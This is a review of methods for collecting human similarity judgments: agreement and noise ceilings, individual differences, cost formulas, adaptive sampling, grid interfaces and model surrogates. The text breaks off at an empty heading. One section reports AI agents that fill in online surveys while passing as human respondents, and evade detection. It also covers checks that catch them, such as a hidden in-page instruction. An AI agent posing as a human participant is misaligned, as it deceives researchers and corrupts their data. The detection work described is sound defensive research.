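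Marti and colleagues put agreement between people at 50% and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. That doesn't follow, because their figures must be on some scale other than a simple rate of agreement, perhaps one that corrects for chance. With two possible answers, two random people agree about half the time on a question that splits the group evenly, and more often on any other question. A simple rate among about 90 people therefore couldn't be as low as 33%, the lowest figure the paper gives for a single concept.

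The paper's main analysis, which doesn't depend on that number, sorts people into groups with similar answers. It uses a statistical model that is biased toward few groups and adds another only when people differ by more than their own inconsistency would explain. This gave 5 to 13 groups per animal and 9 to 19 per politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the numbers of groups were similar.

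People were also mostly unaware of the disagreement. When asked how many others would give the same answer, they typically guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave.

These results are good evidence that people differ in stable ways within a session. They are weaker evidence that people have different concepts, because someone who decides to compare animals by habitat will probably do so for all 36 questions and for the repeats. The model would put that person in a separate group even if they know the same things about finches as everyone else.

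*Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* reports that one of 16 people who arranged pictures of objects produced a very different arrangement from the rest, and said they had grouped the objects by shape instead of by category. That participant presumably knew which objects were animals but used a different criterion. Kim and colleagues found that the criterion changes the map, so when the instructions are open, some disagreement will come from people choosing different criteria. The feature questions partly avoid this problem, but Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about what a word like "interesting" means instead of about the politician.

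### Shared dimensions with personal weights

People could also share a map but differ in how much each dimension matters to them. In the earlier SPoSE example, the dog resembled the wolf as an animal (a similarity of 4) and the toaster as something found at home (1.5), so the model predicted that most people would remove the toaster. For someone who gives "animal" a quarter of the usual weight and "found at home" twice the usual weight, the similarities become 1 and 3, and the model predicts an 84% chance that this person removes the wolf. This person would usually give a different answer from most people, despite agreeing with them about every property of every item.

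Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested this idea on ten public datasets covering about 20,000 people. The model learns a shared map, then estimates each new person's weights from a few of their answers. In one dataset, 504 people made odd-one-out judgments of faces. Using 20 answers from each person raised the model's accuracy on their other answers from 58.8% to 65.0%. For face similarity, the personal model also predicted people's answers better than the majority vote of about 23 others. Since the noise ceiling between people is based on majority votes, this is direct evidence that part of the gap comes from predictable differences between individuals.

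Allowing people to value a dimension in the opposite direction from the majority added little or nothing for faces, but it helped for ratings of artworks. The main dimension for artworks ran from abstract to figurative, and 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the majority on it. The raters' weights still formed a continuous spread with a single peak rather than separate groups. The groups that Marti and colleagues found may also be slices of a continuous range, because a method that sorts people into groups will divide such a range somewhere.

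Higashi's art results concern what people like rather than what they find similar, and they depended heavily on who was asked. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, far fewer of them went against the majority. Differences between people are also hard to measure. When 1,682 people arranged faces by apparent personality, each person's distances between faces correlated at only 0.32 between two halves of the session. But they correlated at 0.39 with the same person's distances on a later day, so they reflected more than a criterion chosen just for that session.

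Noise, choice of criterion and personal weights can together explain most of the THINGS gap without assuming that people have different concepts of a knife or a table. Different concepts are more plausible for politicians, since people believe different things about them. To separate these explanations, a planner can repeat some questions on another day, tell some participants which criterion to use, and collect at least 20 answers from each person. Recruiting by demographic group is a poor substitute for these steps, because Higashi could hardly tell people's age, sex or ancestry from their weights in the face similarity data.

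### Agreement depends on the question

The Levels dataset shows how much agreement varies with the choice of items. In *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 people through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. Each person answered 330 odd-one-out questions about photographs from ImageNet, and each question went to five people. ImageNet is a large collection with a great many dogs and birds, so the researchers balanced the questions across 717 broader classes.

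Muttenthaler and colleagues report a noise ceiling for each of three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse: three different categories | A knife, a wolf and a leaf | 61.92% |
| Fine: three items from one category | Three breeds of dog | 65.92% |
| Class boundary: two from one category, one from another | Two dogs and a toaster | 89.21% |

People agree least on the coarse questions, because three unrelated things often have no obvious odd one out. People also answered the class-boundary questions fastest. Born and colleagues suggest that people use their own strategies when the categories don't determine the answer. Most random questions about a broad collection such as THINGS are coarse, which helps explain its ceiling of about 68%.

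These percentages are not strict upper limits. Models trained with AligNet, the method for which the researchers built Levels, scored up to 93.24% on the class-boundary questions, above the 89.21%, and a model could exceed a true upper limit only by luck. The 89.21% may be closer to how often individuals agree with one another, which a model can exceed by always predicting the most popular answer.

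Five answers per question are also too few to show that people agree at all on a hard question. Born and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and log 3 (about 1.10) when the answers divide evenly among the three items. They took values below 1.10 as a sign of high consistency. But five answers can't divide evenly among three items, so the entropy is always below 1.10, and guessing would produce an average of about 0.85. The comparison between kinds of question is still sound, since all of them had five answers.

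Questions that produce high agreement can still be uninformative. People will predictably pick a toaster as the odd one out beside two dogs, so there is no need to pay them for that answer. A collection made up only of such questions could have an agreement ceiling near 90% and reveal almost nothing about how people see the differences between dogs.

### Agreement between tasks

If similarity judgments measure something about people's concepts, different tasks should produce similar maps. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared three tasks using the same 30 items, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians. An earlier study had asked Dutch-speaking Belgians to list features of each item. Suresh and colleagues added 3,600 triplet comparisons from 18 American workers and all 435 pairwise ratings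 from each of ten others.

Distances based on the feature lists shared 96% of their variance with distances from the triplet comparisons and 84% with those from the pairwise ratings. The 96% match is high given that the feature lists and triplets differed in language, country and decade. The triplet comparisons and the ratings shared only 72%, even though both tasks asked Americans directly about similarity, so the task can matter at least as much as the population.

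However, the choice of items makes high figures likely, because 225 of the 435 pairs consist of a tool and an animal. Any task that separates tools from animals gets the largest differences right, even if its distances among snakes and lizards are wrong. The maps from the triplets and the ratings showed little structure within either category.

*Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* deals with the same problem when comparing people. All but two of the 120 correlations between pairs of participants were significantly above zero. Shared categories alone could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the analysis within categories and found that people also shared structure within most of those tested. Studies that compare tasks should also repeat their analysis within categories.

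Agreement is weaker for some other items and tasks, such as the ratings and free sorts of sounds that Giordano and colleagues compared. The evidence suggests that most tasks can recover the broad structure of concrete objects, but it doesn't show that the finer distances are independent of the task. Suresh and colleagues also gave the tasks to language models, whose answers varied much more from task to task than people's did.

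### Careless workers and answers from AI

Agreement between people is meaningful only if they read the questions and answered them. Random clicking lowers the noise ceiling and makes carelessness look like disagreement. For example, if the true ceiling is 70% and a tenth of the answers are random, the measured ceiling falls to about 66%.

Answers from an AI model can instead raise agreement, because a model tends to give the same answer every time. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and 15% of the responses come from a model that always picks one of them. The share of the most common answer rises from 50% to 57.5%. The data look more reliable, but the map moves towards the similarities implied by the model's answers. If the purpose is to check whether AI systems group things as people do, the test becomes partly circular.

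Hebart and colleagues published a first version of the THINGS paper in July 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. New collections don't have that protection against AI-generated answers. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in surveys and concluded that a coherent answer is no longer evidence of a human respondent. The agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

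The number of AI agents taking surveys is less certain. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform, and most of those flagged behaved more like traditional bots than like agents running on language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers had several times the effect that AI did. Platforms with their own pool of participants did best.

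That study's lead author works for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, and the main detector was Prolific's own. It correctly classified 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and 124 completed by people. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports more worrying results: 6% to 41% of respondents failed AI tests on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those failures may come from careless people, since participants are probably more attentive with a researcher in the room. In both studies, the choice of platform matters a great deal, and a new collection on Mechanical Turk would carry risks that THINGS did not.

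People who do the task themselves may still ask a chatbot for help. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one study showed signs of possible AI use, and cites a task in which up to 24% used a language model after being asked not to. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. Odd-one-out questions give people less reason to ask a chatbot, because clicking a picture takes only about three seconds, which is faster than asking. An agent that completes the whole task is a greater risk for similarity data.

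Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine such agents through a survey 40 times each and found that no single check caught them all.

| Check | Agents caught on every run |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in the page, which people can't see | All five that used Nanobrowser, an open-source browser extension |
| Log of attempts to paste text | Perplexity Comet and GPT Agent |
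| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks | Browser Use and Manus |
| Cloudflare's automated traffic detection | None |

The first three checks together caught all 360 runs. But pasting can reveal an agent only if the task involves typing, and a similarity task may consist entirely of clicks. Adding a short written question would restore that check. Written answers also differed most between agents and the 3,242 people who had taken the same survey. Rilla and colleagues measured that difference between group averages, so it doesn't show how reliably a researcher could identify a single fake respondent. They also didn't try to help the agents evade the checks, as someone paid per survey might.

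Older checks are still needed to catch careless humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes recent papers that attribute most poor-quality answers to people. According to Born's *Human Evaluation (HumanEval) Codebook* (2024), the Levels study mixed in questions with an obvious odd one out, limited each answer to 15 seconds, and recorded when participants switched to another window. An agent that can recognise pictures would pass the obvious questions, so they test attention but can't confirm that a participant is human.

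Researchers should set their exclusion rules before looking at how well people agree. Hebart and colleagues fixed some of theirs in advance and adjusted others to balance data quality against the amount of data lost. Excluding people for disagreeing with the majority would automatically raise the noise ceiling, and it would remove a participant who arranged objects by shape as well as people who clicked at random. Repeating questions is a fairer test because it usually catches random clicking without excluding people whose views are unusual but consistent.

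## What the answers cost and how to need fewer of them

Repeated questions and excluded participants add to the cost of data collection. Researchers can estimate the total before they start, then lower it by choosing more informative questions or by getting several comparisons from each screen.

### The budget formula

If a researcher asks Q different questions and wants R usable answers to each, the cost is

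$$\text{cost} = \frac{Q \times R \times t}{3600} \times w \times \frac{1+f}{u}.$$

Here t is the number of seconds per answer, w is the hourly pay, f is the platform's fee as a fraction of pay, and u is the share of paid answers that the researcher can use.

The seconds per answer should include the time people spend on consent, instructions and practice. Three minutes of this adds 7.2 seconds per answer for someone who answers 25 questions, but only about half a second for someone who answers 380, the average in THINGS. Spreading the questions over more people makes the errors more independent, but it also increases the time per answer.

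Checks and exclusions can reduce u considerably. Tamuz and colleagues, who developed the crowd kernel, used a fifth of their questions to check attention. If exclusions then remove 15% of the remaining answers, as they did in THINGS, u is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. With a fee of, say, one third of pay, the total cost is about twice the pay for the usable answers alone.

### What platforms require researchers to pay

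Prolific requires researchers to pay participants at least $8 (£6) an hour and recommends $12 (£9). It adds its own fee to that, and people who fail a custom screening still receive a small payment. Every participant in a study gets the same fixed amount, however long they take. Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time people took, so a researcher who underestimates that time can end up paying less than the minimum. For example, a researcher who allows 2.8 seconds for each of 100 questions would pay 93 cents to match $12 an hour. If the instructions take another three minutes, the rate falls to $7.30 an hour.

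Another platform, MobLab, sets the same $8 minimum and recommends $10, according to its *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated*. Its fee is a percentage of all payments to participants, including bonuses, and depends on the type of organisation.

Published response times are a better guide for a new budget than published prices for similarity judgments. Many of those prices come from Mechanical Turk, which Amazon scheduled to close permanently on 30 September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. They are also too low to copy. Tamuz and colleagues paid 15 cents for 50 comparisons, which took about two minutes, so workers earned about $4.50 an hour. The payment had started at 10 cents, but some workers complained. Kauffman (2026), who worked on Mechanical Turk full-time, describes the work as typically underpaid in *Mechanical Turk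 is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*.

### Two worked cases

Collecting five ratings for every pair among 100 items means collecting 24,750 ratings, because 100 items form 4,950 pairs. The time this takes depends on the material. People took 3.7 seconds to rate a pair of pictures in the study by Verheyen and colleagues, while Giordano's participants took about 10.4 seconds to rate a pair of recognisable sounds. At $9 to $12 an hour, the pay would be about $230 to $305 for pictures and $640 to $860 for sounds.

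Marjieh and colleagues collected ratings on about this scale, using 100 video clips and paying $9 to $12 an hour. They analysed ratings from 284 people, who each rated 85 pairs in less than half an hour. They therefore paid these people less than $1,704 in total, but they also paid people who failed the headphone test beforehand.

The second case is a collection the size of THINGS, with 4.7 million usable odd-one-out judgments. The figures are estimates of its cost at today's pay, not what Hebart and colleagues spent. Collecting the judgments would take about 6,500 hours at an assumed five seconds per answer, or about 3,700 hours at the median response time of 2.8 seconds that Hebart and colleagues report.

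| Collection | Answers | Seconds each | Hours | Pay at $9 to $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pictures, five ratings per pair | 24,750 | 3.7 | 25 | $230 to $305 |
| 100 sounds, five ratings per pair | 24,750 | 10.4 | 72 | $640 to $860 |
| 1,000 pictures, five ratings per pair | 2.5 million | 3.7 | 2,567 | $23,000 to $31,000 |
| THINGS-sized, assumed time | 4.7 million | 5 | 6,528 | $59,000 to $78,000 |
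| THINGS-sized, median time | 4.7 million | 2.8 | 3,656 | $33,000 to $44,000 |
| The same, with excluded answers | 5.5 million | 2.8 | 4,291 | $39,000 to $51,000 |

The median is probably too low for a budget, because it leaves out instructions and barely reflects the occasional long pause. Five seconds allows for both. If checks, exclusions and fees bring the total to twice the pay for usable answers, as in the illustration above, the THINGS-sized collection would cost roughly $65,000 to $86,000 at 2.8 seconds and $115,000 to $154,000 at five.

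Small maps are cheap by comparison. Sievert and colleagues consider 10,000 answers typical for 50 molecules. At the 2.4 seconds per answer that Tamuz and colleagues measured, those would take under seven hours and cost $80 at $12 an hour, or about $160 with the same extras.

Marjieh and colleagues say that having people rate the similarity of every pair among 1,000 clips would be unaffordable, so they estimated the similarities from people's descriptions of the clips and from neural networks. If researchers ask people for comparisons instead of ratings, the number of questions they need depends partly on which ones they ask.

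### Choosing the next question

Random questions, as in THINGS, rarely compare items within one category. Tamuz and colleagues calculate that when items fall into k groups of equal size, such as an online shop's ties, tie clips and scarves, only about one random question in k² compares items within a single group.

Adaptive sampling uses the answers so far to choose the next question. The crowd kernel does this in rounds:

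1. Ask about ten random questions with each item as the reference.
2. Fit a map to all the answers collected so far.
3. For each item, score a random sample of possible questions by how much the answer should reveal about the item's position.
4. Ask the best question for each item, add the answers, and return to step 2.

To score the questions about one item, the software treats every other item's position as known. It assumes that the item in question sits at the position of one of the others, and uses the earlier answers to calculate how probable each position is. The spread of these probabilities is their entropy, H, which is zero when the position is certain. If ρ is the current set of probabilities, and ρ_b and ρ_c are what it would become after the answers "b" and "c", the expected information from the question is

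$$H(\rho) - p\,H(\rho_b) - (1-p)\,H(\rho_c),$$

where p is the predicted probability of the answer "b".

Suppose the software gives a gecko equal probability of belonging beside the lizard or beside the wolf, which is one bit of uncertainty. It could ask someone whether a gecko is more like a lizard or a wolf. Suppose that, under the model, 90% of people would say "lizard" if the gecko belongs beside the lizard, and 10% would if it belongs beside the wolf. Either answer then changes the odds to nine to one in favor of the animal named. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the answer removes 0.53 bits.

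A question can have an unpredictable answer and still provide no information. If people would split evenly on whether a gecko is more like a leaf or a toaster, regardless of where the gecko belongs, their answers don't help place it. Tamuz and colleagues therefore score questions by expected information instead of picking those whose predicted answers are closest to 50/50.

The choice of response model also matters more for choosing questions than for fitting. Tamuz and colleagues found that a logistic model fitted the answers well but led to poor choices of question. For example, suppose a dog is at 0 on a line, a wolf at 1, a toaster at −10 and a whale at 10, and a coyote belongs with either the dog or the wolf. Under STE's logistic model, asking whether the coyote is more like the dog or the wolf is expected to yield 0.16 bits, while asking whether it is more like the toaster or the whale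 is expected to yield 0.31. The model uses the difference between the squared distances, which changes so much for faraway items that moving the coyote from 0 to 1 shifts the predicted answer from an even split to a near-certain "whale". The crowd kernel uses the ratio of the squared distances, which hardly changes, so the expected yield is less than 0.01 bits for the toaster-or-whale question and close to a full bit for the dog-or-wolf question.

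Tamuz and colleagues tested the method on 225 pictures of ties, floor tiles and flags. They measured how well they could use each map to find a secret picture by asking 20 questions about it. With 10 random and 12 adaptive questions per picture, they got as good a map as with 35 random ones, using 37% fewer questions. They don't expect adaptive questions to help much with very little data, when the map is too poor to guide the choice of questions, or with a great deal, when random questions have already covered everything.

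### Gains that disappear in live use

Later studies disagree about whether adaptive sampling reduces the number of answers needed from real people. *NEXT*, by Jamieson, Jain and colleagues, describes an open-source system for running adaptive methods live with online participants. In their test, 400 people each answered 50 triplet comparisons of 30 computer-generated shapes that differed only in smoothness. The system randomly assigned each question to one of three adaptive methods, to random sampling, or to a separate random set for testing, so each of the five received about 4,000 answers.

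None of the adaptive methods predicted the test answers better than random sampling. One may have been slightly better at identifying which shapes were nearest neighbours, but the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Jamieson and colleagues caution that this was a single experiment and that their implementation may have been at fault. The set of shapes was also small. Four thousand answers are about a third of the 12,180 possible questions and 20 times dn log n, so by the end adaptive methods had little room to reduce the number of answers needed.

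Heim, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information*, did find gains, but without choosing questions live. They collected three people's answers to each of the 296,310 possible comparisons of 85 shoes and took the majority answer as correct. They then tested each method on the stored answers. The method chose questions, looked up the answers, and refitted its map with no time limit before choosing again.

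Their own method also started with information about the pictures. It described each shoe partly by features from an image-recognition network, with weights learned from people's answers, and partly by free coordinates for whatever the features missed. On the shoes, the crowd kernel's adaptive choices started out worse than random ones because its early map was so poor, but the version with features avoided this problem.

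Heim and colleagues found a large advantage for adaptive sampling in a replay of answers about food, but a much smaller one for shoes. The shoes were the fuller test, because the food replay contained answers to only about 36% of the possible questions and the methods could choose only among those. On both sets, adding features generally improved the maps whether the questions were chosen randomly or adaptively, so a researcher who already has good features can benefit from them without adaptive sampling.

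A live system has to work much faster than a replay. Jamieson and colleagues note that people notice delays of more than about 400 milliseconds. After allowing for messages to and from the server, they estimate that 50 to 100 milliseconds remain for processing the answer, updating the map and choosing the next question. The crowd kernel's search could take seconds per item in Tamuz's datasets.

When 100 people answer at once, each taking 2.4 seconds per question, about 42 answers arrive every second. If refitting the map takes ten seconds, the software has to choose some 400 questions from an out-of-date map, and many of them may collect the same information. Updating the map more often leaves less time to search for good questions. Choosing questions in large batches allows a more careful search, but the later questions in each batch can't be based on answers to the earlier ones.

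Delay was probably only part of the problem. When Jamieson and colleagues simulated people who made random errors, under a similar load on the system, one adaptive method clearly beat the others. They suspect that the methods work poorly with real human answers. Adaptive sampling selects questions whose answers can't be predicted from the map, and these may be the ones where people switch criteria or disagree. The replay with shoes removed much of this difficulty by taking the majority of three answers.

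NEXT did show a gain on a different task, in which participants compared captions for a cartoon, two at a time, to find the funniest of 25. Two adaptive methods halved the uncertainty about the leading captions, which means they would need about a quarter as many answers to reach the same certainty. Finding a winner is easier to speed up than fitting a map, because the software can stop asking about captions that keep losing, whereas a map needs a position for every item.

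Sievert and colleagues report that their system, Salmon, needs two to three times fewer answers than random sampling. The statistician Robert Nowak worked on both Salmon and NEXT, so the two results come from overlapping groups. In Salmon, one server shows questions and receives answers while another searches for questions and updates the map. Its developers also changed how it searches. They say extensive experiments and simulations confirm the gain, but their short software paper gives only the overall range, so a planner can't tell which kinds of items, or how many, benefit.

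The likely saving in live use therefore ranges from nothing to about two thirds. For the 50 molecules, that is at most about $107 of a $160 budget, minus $4 a day for Salmon's server, which hardly justifies learning the software. For a collection costing $100,000, the possible saving easily justifies a pilot that randomly assigns questions to adaptive or random sampling, as NEXT did.

### More comparisons on each screen

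Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, changed the task's interface instead of how triplets are sampled. They showed people a picture of a reference dish beside a grid of n others and asked them to mark the k that would taste most similar. Each marked dish counts as closer to the reference than each unmarked one, so one grid gives k(n−k) triplet comparisons. Marking four of 16 dishes gives 4 × 12 = 48.

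They used 100 food pictures and paid one cent per screen, whatever the size of the grid. They obtained 189,519 different comparisons from 14,088 screens for $158.30. They calculate that collecting the same number one at a time would have cost $2,627.63. They measured quality by fitting a reference map to all the grid answers and counting how often a map made from $1 worth of screens contradicted it. Guessing would give an error of 0.5.

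| Display | Comparisons per screen | Error after $1 | Seconds per screen | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random comparison | 1 | 0.477 | – | – |
| One comparison, chosen by the crowd kernel | 1 | 0.403 | – | – |
| Mark 2 of 4 | 4 | 0.369 | 3.45 | $10.45 |
| Mark 2 of 8 | 12 | 0.311 | 5.79 | $6.22 |
| Mark 4 of 8 | 16 | 0.273 | 7.65 | $4.71 |
| Mark 4 of 12 | 32 | 0.235 | 8.67 | $4.15 |
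| Mark 4 of 16 | 48 | 0.231 | 9.59 | $3.76 |

For the same money, changing the page shown to workers reduced the error far more than changing the sampling. Wilber and colleagues write that the crowd kernel did not outperform random sampling, although their table shows a lower error for it. Either way, it did worse than even the four-picture grid on which workers marked two. A map from the 16-picture grid cost $0.75, while one of similar quality from single random comparisons cost $5.00.

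The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method. The single comparisons came from the reference map instead of from people, so they contained no human error. But the researchers had fitted the reference map to the grid answers, which favoured the grids.

Part of the saving also came from paying people less for their time. Workers took nearly ten seconds to complete a screen of 16 pictures and earned one cent for it. That is $3.76 an hour, less than half of Prolific's minimum. At $12 an hour, the same screen would cost 3.2 cents. A single comparison takes about 2.4 seconds according to Tamuz and colleagues, while the quickest comparable task in Wilber's study, marking one picture of four, took 3.6 seconds. At equal hourly pay, the nearly sevenfold saving therefore shrinks to between 1.7 and 2.5 times, depending on which of these two times is the baseline.

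That is about as much as Salmon's developers report for adaptive sampling, but a grid should be tried first because it doesn't require fitting the map while answers come in, and any survey tool that shows pictures can display one. Wilber and colleagues recommend the largest grid that still pays at least $6 an hour. They also recommend having people mark half of the pictures, because k(n−k) is greatest when k is n/2. Under today's pay rules, it makes more sense to fix the hourly pay first, time a few grid sizes in a pilot, and choose the one that gives the best map per hour of work.

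### Ranking questions

A grid doesn't reveal which of the marked pictures is closest to the reference. Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019), in *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, asked people to rank the pictures instead, and combined this with adaptive sampling. Their method, InfoTuple, scores each possible ranking question by

$$H(\text{ranking} \mid \text{answers so far}) - H(\text{ranking} \mid \text{true map}).$$

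The first term is high when the current map can't predict the ranking. The second is high when people would rank the items inconsistently even if the map were known, so subtracting it rules out questions that are merely confusing. The crowd kernel scores a question only by what it reveals about the reference item, whereas InfoTuple also counts what it reveals about the other items.

The researchers collected 192,000 answers about 3,000 food pictures from more than 7,000 people on Mechanical Turk. Each question asked people to compare either two or four pictures with a reference. InfoTuple chose the pictures for some questions, and the others used random pictures. The researchers then tested how well the resulting maps predicted 1,200 comparisons from an earlier dataset. For the same total answering time, InfoTuple's questions gave better maps than random ones, and ranking four pictures gave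 better maps than comparing two. This was a live test with real people, so it also counts in favour of adaptive sampling. The maps started from 5,000 existing comparisons, which should have helped with the difficult first rounds.

In a separate test with up to nine pictures to rank, the time per question rose modestly up to six pictures and much more after that. Ranking six pictures gives at most as much information as nine or ten yes-or-no answers.

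Canal and colleagues also found that rankings of four pictures were more consistent with one another than comparisons of two. They suggest that the extra pictures provide context that makes ambiguous comparisons easier. Their quality check may account for some of the difference. People answered questions in batches of 25, with one question repeated, and the researchers discarded the batch if the two answers differed. Someone clicking at random would pass this check half the time with two pictures, but only one time in 24 with four. The check therefore removed careless answers more effectively from the rankings, but it also discarded more batches from honest people who had swapped two similar pictures.

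### Linked answers and reuse

Like the comparisons from a ranking, the 48 comparisons from one grid are linked, and together they carry at most as much information as about 11 yes-or-no answers. If someone misreads the reference picture, many of the 48 may be wrong at once. Canal and colleagues warn that researchers often treat comparisons from one ranking as independent. They fitted their maps only to comparisons between neighbours in each ranking, which gives three comparisons for four pictures instead of six.

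Treating linked comparisons as independent makes a map look more certain than it is. If comparisons from one screen end up in both the training and test data, the test results also look too good, because the map has already been fitted to part of the answer. Researchers should keep each screen's comparisons together when they split the data or run a bootstrap.

Grids also cover the items unevenly. When a person marks four of 16 pictures, each marked picture appears in 12 of the resulting comparisons and each unmarked one in four. Foods that resemble many others therefore appear more often. In two samples of 59,520 comparisons each, one from grids and one from random comparisons, each food appeared about 1,785 times on average, but the standard deviation was 187 for the grids and 36 for the random comparisons. The positions of foods that appear less often will usually be less precise on the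 map, so a researcher may want to show those foods more often.

Adaptive sampling also makes the data harder to reuse, because it selects questions for which one model's predictions are uncertain at the time. This doesn't distort the fit if the model describes people's answers correctly, but otherwise the fitted map depends on which questions were selected. Adaptively chosen questions also tend to be harder than average, so their noise ceiling and prediction accuracy aren't comparable with those from random questions.

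Jamieson and colleagues point out that to repeat an adaptive study, others need the complete system that chose the questions as well as the answers. Models also change over time. *The Practical Challenges of Active Learning* (2019) describes a project to label Thai sentences that switched to a new model partway through, after the old one had helped choose sentences. The project had also collected a random sample alongside the chosen one. The THINGS answers were easier to reuse because the main collection sampled its questions at random, so researchers could fit VICE to answers that others had first analysed with SPoSE. An adaptive collection can keep some of this flexibility by choosing about a fifth of its questions at random, and the answers to those questions can also serve as the test set.

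## Using models in place of human judges

Better questions and fuller screens might halve the cost of a large collection. Replacing human judges with a surrogate, a model that predicts their similarity judgments, could cut the cost by a factor of a hundred.

Researchers can have people describe each item, then use software to compare the descriptions. They can also take a neural network already trained for another task, such as recognising objects, and calculate similarities from the numbers it computes for each item. Or they can ask a language model to judge similarity, as they would ask a participant. The table shows how the human work grows with the number of items, n.

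| Method | Human answers for n items | For 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Rating every pair five times | 5n(n−1)/2 | 2.5 million ratings |
| Describing each item ten times | 10n | 10,000 descriptions |
| Reading similarity off a pretrained network | None | None |
| Asking a language model | None | None |

"None" leaves out the human answers that a researcher needs to check the surrogate.

### Comparing descriptions

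Marjieh and colleagues collected about ten descriptions for each of 1,000 recordings of actors speaking and 1,000 video clips of people doing things. A language model turned each description into a list of numbers, and the researchers averaged the lists for each item. The similarity of two items with average lists u and v is then the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

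If the lists are (2, 1) for a dog, (2, 0) for a wolf and (0, 1.5) for a toaster, the cosine is 0.89 for dog and wolf, 0.45 for dog and toaster, and 0 for wolf and toaster. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers.

Participants spent a median of 187 seconds in total describing each recording. Describing a thousand recordings would therefore take about 52 hours and cost $470 to $620 at $9 to $12 an hour. At the 10.4 seconds per pair that Giordano's participants took, rating every pair five times would take about 7,200 hours and cost $65,000 to $87,000.

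The researchers also collected tags of one or two words. Each participant saw the tags that earlier participants had given an item, rated their relevance, flagged bad ones and added any that were missing. On the video clips, similarities based on the final tags correlated at 0.74 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.44 for tags from the first round. The activity labels that came with the clips reached 0.64, so it is worth testing existing labels before paying for new ones.

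Marjieh and colleagues used about five ratings for each of 31,320 pairs to compare descriptions and tags with 611 pretrained networks. The pairs came from three sets of 120 pictures each, 100 of the recordings and 100 of the clips. Their released data, including descriptions and tags, contain 206,339 human judgments.

| Surrogate | Material | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Best type of network | Pictures | 0.66 |
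| Best network | Speech | 0.51 |
| Best network | Video | 0.65 |
| People's tags | Video | 0.74 |
| GPT-3, given people's tags | Pictures | 0.62 |
| Machine-written captions | Pictures | 0.29 |

On average, methods based on language beat the networks for pictures, speech and video, but combining the two did best. The combined method joined the numbers from the best language model to those from the five best networks, and used ratings of the pairs among just 20 items to set the balance between them. Even this combination fell short of the reliability of the human ratings.

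The descriptions had an advantage over the networks because raters judged how similar the speakers' emotions were, and the researchers had told the describers to write about emotions. Most of the speech networks had no such guidance, and some may have grouped recordings by voice. Descriptions are therefore useful for measuring similarity in one particular respect, since people can describe only that respect.

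GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rated each pair of pictures using people's tags for both pictures and three worked examples. This method required only 12 human-rated pairs, but people still had to tag every picture. Machine-written captions would have removed that step, but those from the three captioning models in the study were of little use for this purpose.

Some older figures are not directly comparable with correlations because they give the share of variance explained, which is the square of a correlation. *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2022) reports that labels combined with about 15 descriptions per picture explained 0.66 of the variance in ratings of new pictures, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.81. A vision network explained 0.49. For both results, the researchers used human ratings of other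 pictures to decide how much weight to give each number in a list. Without this adjustment, the descriptions alone explained 0.23. Results varied by category, from 0.44 for fruits to 0.85 for cars.

### Captions from newer models

Newer models write much better captions. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) had five vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, describe photographs in at most two sentences. They used five language models to compare the captions. Their human data came from eight people who had each arranged the same 100 photographs on a screen by similarity.

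Captions by the model Pixtral, compared using the language model Qwen3 Embedding, predicted a person's arrangement of the pictures almost as well as the mean of seven other people's arrangements did, with no human work per picture. They came near the lower bound of the noise ceiling, which is the average correlation between one person's distances and the mean of the other seven people's. They also matched the arrangements better than any of the vision networks in the study.

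This is an easier target than in the 611-network study, where the ceiling was the reliability of ratings averaged over several people. Bavaresco and colleagues also chose the best-fitting layer of the language model for each person, which will have raised the scores somewhat.

The machine captions also beat human ones, but the human baseline was a single caption of about 11 words, chosen at random from five, while Pixtral's captions averaged 31 words. In a separate test that predicted brain activity, averaging all five human captions did as well as using single machine-written ones. The evidence is still good enough that a planner with everyday photographs should try machine-written captions before paying for human ones.

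### Reading similarity off a network

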